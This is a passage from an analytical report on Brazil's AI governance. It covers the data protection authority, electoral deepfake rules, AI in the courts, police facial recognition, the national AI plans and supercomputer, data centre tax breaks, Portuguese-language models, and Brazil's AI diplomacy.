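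Two government decrees of 20 May 2026 then gave the ANPD further regulatory, inspection and penalty powers over such images. The ANPD combined its checks on AI-manipulated intimate images with those under the new child protection law, the ECA Digital. In late November it was working with the Justice Ministry and the Federal Police to inspect platforms' safeguards against AI images of child sexual abuse, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

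The ANPD has grown from a very small base to take on this work. It started in 2020 with 36 management posts and only staff on loan from other public bodies. A provisional measure of September 2025, which became law in February 2026, turned it into a regulatory agency with 200 permanent specialist posts. It also has permission to hire 213 temporary staff for up to five years, and expected them to arrive during 2026, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026).

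The ANPD concluded no sanction cases in 2025 and published neither of the two new rules it had planned for that year. The average length of a sanction case had already risen from 474 days in 2023 to 609 in 2024. In August 2026, however, the agency fined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, R$153.7 million for five violations involving children's data (ANPD, 2026). The case was not about AI, and ByteDance could still appeal, but the fine shows that the agency can impose large penalties.

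The ANPD's workload is also growing. After suspending live broadcasts on Discord, the agency planned to check other platforms and AI tools, including ChatGPT (Panho, *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*, 2026). It is setting up an AI centre to train staff and analyse systems (Lobato, *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, 2026). It also sought outside consultants for studies of AI and child protection (TeleSíntese, *ANPD seleciona consultores para estudos sobre IA e ECA Digital*, 2026). Technology companies worry that the Justice Ministry will take over part of the agency's role (Machado da Costa, *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*, 2026).

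The ANPD currently lacks the capacity to coordinate the SIA, a role the AI bill would add to its existing work. The new posts could close much of the gap, but many are temporary, and the agency needs the same people for the child protection law.

### AI in election campaigns

The TSE runs and regulates Brazil's elections. Its *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) is based on the Electoral Code and the 1997 elections law. The 1997 law requires the court to issue its rules by 5 March of an election year and forbids it to restrict rights or create penalties that the law does not contain.

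The 2024 resolution requires campaigns to label images, audio and video that they make or alter with AI. Campaigns may use chatbots and avatars if they identify them as such, but may not use them to impersonate the candidate or another real person. The resolution bans deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy, even if the person shown has agreed. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their registration or, if elected, their office. Platforms must act against serious electoral falsehoods and share liability if they do not immediately remove certain material, including unlabelled AI content and hate speech.

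Resolution 23.755, of 2 March 2026, added rules for the general election that October. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, analyse the main changes:

- AI services may not rank or recommend candidates or advise anyone how to vote, even if the user asks.
- AI services may not create or alter nude or sexual images of candidates.
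- From 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it, nobody may post new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.
- Platforms must remove copies of content that an electoral court has already ordered offline, without waiting for a new order.
- Platforms must write compliance plans with deadlines and measurable indicators.
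- A judge may require the person responsible for AI content to prove that it is lawful, if manipulation would be too hard for the other side to prove.

The chatbot rule responds to a change in how people get information. A 2025 survey by the research group Aláfia Lab, cited by Boselli and colleagues, found that 9.7% of Brazilians, and 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34, used chatbots as a source of information. Chatbots often give wrong answers about candidates, and because the conversations are private, nobody else sees the errors to correct them. But the rule may also block useful answers, such as which candidates support a certain tax, because a company may fear that any list of names counts as a recommendation.

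During the 2024 campaign, fake nude images of Tabata Amaral and Marina Helena, both candidates for mayor of São Paulo, circulated online. Election observers collected short TikTok videos between 4 September and 28 October. They hypothesised that candidates and supporters would use AI more for humour and satire than for disinformation. IDP's *Construindo Consensos* examined how regional electoral courts ruled on deepfakes. It describes a doctrine of "electoral indifference", under which these courts have no power over content unrelated to the contest.

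Court decisions cover only material that someone challenged, and TikTok videos do not show what people sent each other on WhatsApp. Neither method could establish whether the rules prevented deepfakes or whether campaigns had little use for deepfakes.

In 2026 the court could also examine what platforms promised to do. X (2026) filed a compliance plan in August that covers its social network and Grok. The electoral courts published the plan online, which partly answers Boselli and colleagues' complaint that the resolution does not clearly require publication. A week before the run-off, the government asked the ANPD and federal prosecutors to investigate Meta and sought an audit of its automated systems (Marques (2026), in *Governo acionou ANPD e MPF para apurar se Meta violou leis digitais*). The ANPD gave Meta five days to explain its criteria for restricting content and how users could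 appeal, according to Macia (2026), in *ANPD cobra Meta por bloqueios e remoção de conteúdos*. Lula was a candidate, so the agency's independence from the government mattered a great deal.

The main objection to the TSE's rules is that they restrict lawful speech. The definition of a deepfake covers any synthetic audio or video that alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. A literal reading bans even obvious parody, while a narrower one covers only realistic content that looks authentic. Boselli and colleagues say the electoral courts have not settled on either reading. They also warn that a campaign could use the burden-of-proof rule against a rival's genuine video, because someone who only shared it may be unable to show how it was made.

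The text addresses part of this concern by requiring judges to give reasons before they shift the burden of proof. The STF considered the broader charge of censorship in 2022, when it ruled on an earlier TSE resolution against electoral disinformation. The majority held that the TSE had acted within its powers and that freedom of expression does not protect falsehoods that threaten the integrity of an election. The ruling settled the TSE's authority for now, although three of the TSE's seven judges also sit on the STF, but left open how to treat satire. The TSE could have resolved that question in 2026 by narrowing the definition.

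### AI in the courts

Brazilian courts have about 80 million pending cases, which makes AI attractive to them. The constitution gives the National Council of Justice (CNJ) control over the courts' administration and judges' professional duties. In March 2025 the CNJ used this power to adopt Resolution 615, which replaced rules from 2020 that predated generative AI.

The resolution sorts court AI into tiers, much as the AI bill does. It prohibits systems that predict crimes or reoffending as a basis for rulings, rank people by their behaviour or social situation to judge their claims, read emotions from biometric data, or do not allow human review. High-risk uses include weighing evidence and concluding how the law applies to the facts of a case. Courts must assess the impact of high-risk systems and monitor them. Summarising files, transcribing hearings and drafting texts for a judge to revise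 are low-risk.

Judges may use generative AI for support, but they must check the results and remain fully responsible for their decisions. They do not have to tell the parties that they used it, so a losing party might not find out. The use must be recorded in the court's internal system, where an auditor could find it.

In 2023, a federal judge signed a ruling that cited Superior Court of Justice precedents ChatGPT had invented. The losing side's lawyer noticed, and the National Council of Justice (CNJ) opened an inquiry. The judge blamed an assistant's mistake and a heavy workload. Under Resolution 615, the judge would be responsible regardless of who wrote the draft, but a judge who signs hundreds of rulings a month may still miss such errors.

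The STF launched its own tool, MARIA, in December 2024. It drafts case summaries and reports on appeals, and prepares a first analysis of complaints that a lower court has disobeyed an STF ruling. The STJ launched Logos in February 2025 to help its staff analyse appeals and draft decisions. Resolution 615 binds the STJ in its administrative work but not the STF, because the CNJ has no authority over the country's highest court. MARIA is therefore subject to the STF's own rules instead. The AI bill would cover both courts.

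### Facial recognition and the police

Bahia began using live facial recognition in December 2018 and made its first arrest with it during the 2019 carnival. The system compares the faces of passers-by with photographs of people wanted by the courts and alerts nearby officers when it finds a match. The state had counted more than 1,000 arrests by the end of 2023. The city of São Paulo runs a similar programme, Smart Sampa, with more than 20,000 cameras. By mid-2025 the city had counted more than 1,000 captured fugitives, not including people caught on camera committing crimes.

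Police and city officials argue that the cameras find missing people and dangerous fugitives who would otherwise stay free. São Paulo says its system sends an alert only when two faces are at least 92% similar, and that officers check a person's identity before making an arrest. Finding these people is a real benefit, but arrest counts do not show that crime fell, or how many of those arrested the police would have found anyway.

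Even a facial recognition system that is rarely wrong about a single face can produce mostly useless alerts, because so few passers-by are wanted. At a four-day street festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, in 2019, cameras scanned more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts, or about one for every 1,440 faces. Police executed 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. The other 98% of alerts did not lead to police executing a warrant, though some may have been correct matches to people whom officers failed to reach.

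In Bahia, a man spent 26 days in jail in 2023 after a false facial recognition match. São Paulo acknowledged in its first transparency report on Smart Sampa that officers had taken 23 people to police stations because of misidentification. In Sergipe, police led a young Black man out of a football stadium in front of the crowd in April 2024 after a false match, and the state then suspended its system. The Federal Public Defender's Office and the research centre CESeC counted 24 such failures across Brazil between 2019 and April 2025. The true number is probably higher, since nobody has to report them.

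The best-known figure on race also comes from CESeC researchers, who recorded 151 arrests through facial recognition in four states between March and October 2019. They could establish race in 42 cases, and 38 of those people (90.5%) were Black. This does not prove that the software is biased, because the sample is small, more than half of the 151 arrests took place in Bahia, where about 80% of people are Black, and the list of wanted people reflects earlier decisions by police and judges. But even software that recognises every face equally well can reproduce an existing racial disparity.

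Civil-society groups launched the campaign *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("Take my face out of your sights") in 2022 to seek a complete ban on facial recognition in public security. They argue that the cameras treat everyone as a suspect and expose Black people to more police violence, so greater accuracy would not solve the problem. This is their main disagreement with those who would accept the technology with better software and judicial control. By April 2025, the Public Defender's Office and CESeC had counted 376 active facial recognition projects, which could cover about 40% of the population.

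The courts have not stopped this expansion. In May 2023 a São Paulo judge suspended the tender for Smart Sampa over concerns about privacy and racial discrimination, but the state appeals court reversed the order within days.

No federal statute sets specific conditions for police use of live facial recognition. The LGPD exempts data processing solely for public security and criminal investigation and leaves it to a separate law, which Congress has not passed. The ANPD can request impact reports and make recommendations, but it cannot apply the LGPD's ordinary rules to such processing. A Justice Ministry ordinance of June 2025 limits live biometric identification by federal forces, and by state and local forces when they use certain federal funds. Its exceptions include searches for people wanted on arrest warrants, which are the main use of live facial recognition in Bahia and São Paulo.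 The AI bill would also allow these searches, so the programmes could continue but would come under federal law.

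## National AI plans, computing and diplomacy

Brazil depends on foreign companies for its advanced chips, much of its cloud computing and the leading AI models. Lula's government cites this dependence when it funds computing in Brazil and when it calls for global AI rules to be made at the United Nations. The wish to depend less on others explains much of its AI policy, but not the tax breaks for foreign data centres or the campaign against autonomous weapons.

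### Two national plans

The science ministry issued the first plan, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA), in April 2021. It set out nine areas of work and general aims such as ethical principles, steady research funding and trained staff. Critics objected that it gave no targets or budget and did not assign responsibility for each action. The federal audit court, TCU (2024), later warned that the AI bills before Congress could put these general aims at risk.

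The second plan, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), runs from 2024 to 2028. Lula received it in July 2024, and the government published the final text in mid-2025. The science ministry's director for digital technology, Valadares, in *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, divides the money among five areas and a set of short-term projects:

| Area | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
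| AI for business innovation | 13.79 | 59.4% |
| Infrastructure and development | 5.79 | 24.9% |
| Public services | 1.96 | 8.4% |
| Training and public awareness | 1.15 | 5.0% |
| Short-term projects | 0.44 | 1.9% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 | 0.4% |

These add up to R$23.23 billion, but the ministry's breakdown by funding source still adds up to R$23.03 billion, the total in an earlier version of the slides, *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024).

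Loans make up R$12.72 billion, or 55% of the total. Grants from the national science fund, the FNDCT, supply R$5.57 billion, and the ordinary federal budget supplies R$2.90 billion, which the government has to confirm each year. These are the two main sources of public money that does not have to be repaid, and together they provide about R$8.5 billion, or 37%. The rest comes from private companies, state companies and other sources.

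The government has not published how much of the plan's spending is new. The ministry placed some of the plan's actions inside existing FNDCT programmes and created one new programme, IA Brasil. The largest action, R$9.1 billion for AI in industrial policy, receives no FNDCT grants, according to a government funding table. It probably relies mostly on loans, so its size depends on how much companies want to borrow. Cheap credit can prompt new investment, but some of these companies would have invested anyway.

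By August 2025 the government had delivered or started 31% of the plan's actions and expected to launch another 48% by the end of that year. Lending had moved fastest, with R$5.7 billion paid out to 787 company projects. The ministry was also supporting seven national AI research institutes, against a target of four. Training was far behind, as the government had trained only 12,000 of the 115,000 civil servants it wanted to reach by 2026. The largest infrastructure project, a new supercomputer, still had no supplier in November 2026.

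PBIA improves on EBIA by having a budget, but it only partly answers the other two criticisms. Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), an evaluation by the Senate's science committee, found that both plans lacked quantified targets with deadlines. This is too harsh on PBIA, which has numerical targets for institutes, projects and training, but the plan does have few measures of what its spending achieves. A working group of 15 ministries and agencies must report on PBIA every year, yet the committee found no formal division of responsibilities among them. It also found no public table of authorised and actual spending by year.

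The evaluation's rapporteur, Marcos Pontes, issued EBIA as minister and now sits with the opposition. This gave him a reason to judge the first plan more leniently than the second, but the committee faulted both on the same points. The computer scientist Nina da Hora reached a similar view after Lula's re-election. In *A IA brasileira não começa do zero, mas precisa de direção*, da Hora (2026) argues that Brazil already has the parts of an AI policy and that the next government has to make them work together.

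### The supercomputers

Brazil's main public research computer is Santos Dumont, at the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) in Petrópolis. Equipment installed in late 2024 raised its capacity from about 5 petaflops to around 20 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). The upgrade put it 107th on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. Valadares calls it the fastest in Latin America, although the oil company Petrobras had a faster one, Pégaso.

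The government wants a much larger machine for training and running AI models, to be shared by public bodies, universities and Brazilian companies, but its plans have changed repeatedly. The goal in PBIA's final text was to have one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers (LNCC's *Final Version*, 2025). As of 12 August 2026, the government was expected to buy two machines, one American and one Chinese, for about R$2 billion (Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores*, 2026). Eight days later, Lula announced only one, to be located in Macaíba, Rio Grande do Norte, and the goal was now a place in the world's top ten (InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador entre os 10 maiores do mundo*, 2026).

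The supercomputer would cost about R$1 billion. At least another R$1.3 billion would go to advanced computing and chip development, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). The package also included a "Brazilian cloud" and a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek, which the government presented as a way to reduce foreign dependence (Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*). The partnership makes Brazil less dependent on American companies but still leaves it reliant on foreign ones. It could also add to the trade dispute with Washington, because both Chinese companies are under US export restrictions.

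The purchase then stalled. The foundation that buys equipment for LNCC postponed the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November, after the presidential run-off. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, pointed out that a new government could therefore inherit the project. Lula's victory removed that risk, but on 29 October the foundation suspended the tender again to revise the specifications, and it set no new date.

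Bidders will have 35 working days to respond once the foundation republishes the tender, so the foundation will probably choose a supplier in 2027. Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, found several contradictions for the foundation to resolve. For example, one document requires the supplier to guarantee 5% of the contract's value, while another requires 10%, a difference of about R$48 million. The supplier may take up to 520 days to deliver, so the machine could arrive in 2028 or 2029. By then, a computer designed to rank in today's top ten may rank well below the top ten.

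The tender for the computer gives 70% of the score to technical quality, 20% to production in Brazil and 10% to price. Assembly alone can count as local production, and the AI chips would probably come from a foreign manufacturer. Owning the computer would give Brazil control over who uses it and where the data are stored, but a foreign government could still restrict access to spare parts or the next generation of chips. The supplier must provide some temporary computing capacity until the computer is ready, but the documents do not clearly require that capacity to be in Brazil.

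### Tax breaks for data centres

Redata is a special tax regime that offers tax breaks to companies of any nationality for building data centres in Brazil. The government created it by provisional measure in September 2025, but Congress let the measure lapse without a vote. A replacement bill passed the Senate on 1 September 2026, and Lula signed it two weeks later as Law 15.504 (Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026* (2026)). A second law, which Lula signed with a partial veto, exempts the tax breaks from certain budget restrictions (Senado Federal (2026)).

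The regime suspends federal taxes on servers and other equipment, and the suspension can become permanent if the company meets the conditions. Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil* and a law firm's note, BMA's *Redata*, set out the main ones:

- The company must offer at least 10% of the subsidised capacity to the Brazilian market, or invest an extra 10% of the equipment's value in research and development.
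- It must invest 2% of the equipment's value in research and development in any case.
- All its electricity must come from renewable or "low-emission" sources.
- It may use no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

In the North, Northeast and Centre-West, the first two requirements fall by a fifth, to 8% and 1.6%. A company that installs R$1 billion of equipment in São Paulo, where the full rates apply, would have to invest R$20 million in research. It could export all its computing services if it invested another R$100 million.

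The main dispute was over how to power the new data centres. The Chamber had required "clean or renewable" sources. The Senate changed this to "renewable or low-emission" and removed a definition of low emission during the vote, which leaves the energy ministry to decide whether natural gas qualifies. The minister, Alexandre Silveira, said the next day that it should. The Senate classed the change as one of wording, so the bill did not go back to the Chamber, even though the change could determine whether the data centres run on fossil fuel.

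The federal energy planning company expects data centres to need 5.6 gigawatts by 2030 and 20 gigawatts within ten years, and Redata should make that demand arrive sooner. Twenty gigawatts is roughly a fifth of Brazil's current peak demand, so the choice of fuel will affect the whole grid.

The water limit is much stricter. Under it, a data centre whose computers draw a constant 100 megawatts could use about 44 million litres a year. At a commonly cited industry average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, it would use 36 times as much. But cooling with less water often takes more electricity, and the limit does not normally count the water that power stations use.

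Critics also say that the law subsidises foreign firms and that its environmental protections are vague, and they are particularly concerned about Indigenous and Quilombola territories, according to MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026). Quilombolas are communities descended from people who escaped slavery. In Ceará, the Anacé people have opposed a data centre planned for TikTok. In August 2026, a Senate committee was still holding hearings on the social and territorial effects of data centres (Senado Federal).

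Congress expected Redata, the special tax regime for data centres, to cost R$7 billion in tax revenue over three years, according to Lokmat Times' *Brazilian Chamber approves special tax regime for Data Centres*. PBIA, the national AI plan, takes a similar amount, R$8.5 billion, from grants and the federal budget over five years. The tax breaks may bring investment, jobs and faster local services, but they do little for Brazil's independence, because a foreign owner decides what runs on the machines and its home government can give it orders.

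### Models in Portuguese

Maritaca AI, a company in Campinas, adapts existing models to Portuguese through continued pretraining. It takes a model trained mostly on English text, trains it further to predict the next word in Portuguese text, and then trains it to follow instructions. For its first models, in 2023, Maritaca started from open models such as Meta's LLaMA and used 3% or less of their original training budget. The largest, Sabiá-65B, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 14 sets of Portuguese tests.

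In a late 2024 technical report, Maritaca compared a later model, Sabiá-3, with the leading general models on Brazilian academic and professional exams. Sabiá-3 matched their average score at a third to a quarter of the price per token, the fragment of text that companies charge for. Maritaca ran the comparison itself, and general models have improved greatly since then. The result supports the claim that specialising saves money, but it does not show that a Brazilian model can compete with the best models of 2026.

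Public institutions have similar projects. The Federal University of Goiás helped adapt Google's open model Gemma to Portuguese to create GAIA, and the state of Piauí is developing SoberanIA. In PBIA, the government also promises to fund large Portuguese-language models. Building on a foreign model gives Brazil partial independence, because the original developer can stop releasing new models but cannot take back copies that Brazilians have already downloaded.

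### The G20 and BRICS

In 2024 Brazil chaired the G20, and in 2025 it chaired BRICS, a group of large developing countries that includes China, India and Russia. It used both positions to focus the AI debate on development and unequal access.

In the Rio de Janeiro declaration of November 2024, G20 leaders supported a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI that would limit its risks. They listed transparency, human oversight, bias and privacy among the issues to address, and recognised the UN's role alongside other forums. Their digital ministers, meeting in Maceió that September, had already linked AI to digital inclusion and the integrity of information. These are political commitments without deadlines or penalties, and the leaders did not mention catastrophic risk from AI.

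BRICS leaders went further on sovereignty in a separate statement on AI governance, adopted in Rio on 6 July 2025. They wanted the UN at the centre of global governance and affirmed each country's right to regulate AI within its borders. They also called for fair competition, wider access to technology for developing countries, and ways to pay fairly for the use of protected content. The call for fair payment resembles the copyright chapter of Brazil's bill. The leaders did not commit their countries to testing the most powerful models before release or to limiting their capabilities.

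The wish for independence explains these texts better than it explains any other part of Brazil's AI diplomacy. But the members depend on others to different degrees. China has leading AI companies of its own, and wider access for developing countries also brings those companies more customers.

### The AI summits

Since 2023, a series of international summits has dealt with AI. Brazil has signed the main declarations of three of the first four:

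| Summit | Did Brazil sign? | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models |
| Seoul, 2024 | No | Ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, 2025 | Yes | Concentrated on inclusion and sustainability |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Concentrated on access and development, with voluntary commitments |

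Brazil has therefore accepted in writing that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but it did not join the ministers who tried to define when a model becomes too dangerous. It also stayed outside the network of government AI safety institutes that ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Kenya, launched in 2024. However, André de Carvalho of the University of São Paulo represented Brazil on the panel that advised the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired.

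### UNESCO and the United Nations

Brazil was among the 193 countries that adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO helps countries assess their laws and institutions against it, and Brazil has done such an assessment.

Lula has argued at the UN General Assembly that a few companies and countries should not control AI, and that every state should have a say in its rules. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies that partly meet this demand. A scientific panel of 40 experts, including Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco, each year summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. A Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together and is due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026, then in New York in 2027. Neither body can issue binding rules or address military uses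 of AI.

### Autonomous weapons

Brazil has asked for stronger rules on weapons than on any other use of AI. It wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot operate under meaningful human control and regulate the rest. In February 2023 it joined more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states in the Belén Communiqué, issued in Costa Rica, which called for urgent negotiations on such a treaty. It has also voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on the subject.

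Most of the formal talks take place in Geneva, under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. The Brazilian diplomat Flávio Damico chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023. The group then received a mandate to draft elements of an instrument that may or may not be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a treaty that more than 120 countries want. Supporters could negotiate through the General Assembly, where a majority can act, but the main military powers might then refuse to join.

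This position fits better with Brazil's long support for disarmament and international law than with its pursuit of technological independence, since a treaty would restrict Brazil's own industry too. In 2017 Brazil was the first country to sign the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Brazil is less strict at home. The AI bill's ban on autonomous weapons would probably not bind the armed forces. In August 2026 the Defence Ministry adopted a military AI policy aimed at using home-grown technology and fewer foreign suppliers (Queiroz, 2026, *Defesa cria IA militar e busca recursos em fundo bilionário da Ciência*). Brazil can develop military AI and support a treaty without contradiction if people keep control of the weapons, but a domestic law requiring that control would make its case abroad more convincing.

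### For and against a UN-centred approach

The best argument for working through the UN is that most countries have no say in other forums. In 2024 a UN advisory body, whose members included the Brazilian lawyer Estela Aranha, examined seven major international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. AI will affect these countries whether or not they help write the rules. They are also more likely to apply rules they helped write, which matters for any restriction that a company could escape by moving its computers abroad.

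Critics answer that the UN is slow and has no power over the few companies that build the most capable models. The United States, where many of those companies are based, has rejected centralised global governance of AI and voted against the appointment of the scientific panel. Some critics also fear that authoritarian governments would use global rules to justify censorship or surveillance, and the BRICS language on sovereignty does little to prevent that.

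Speed matters most for catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model could appear before a UN process reaches agreement. A smaller group of countries could act sooner, but an agreement to limit or halt the most powerful systems would need both the United States and China to take part, as well as inspections of large data centres and their chips. Brazil has working relations with both governments and could press for such an agreement, but the main G20 and BRICS texts adopted under its presidencies do not include a call for one.
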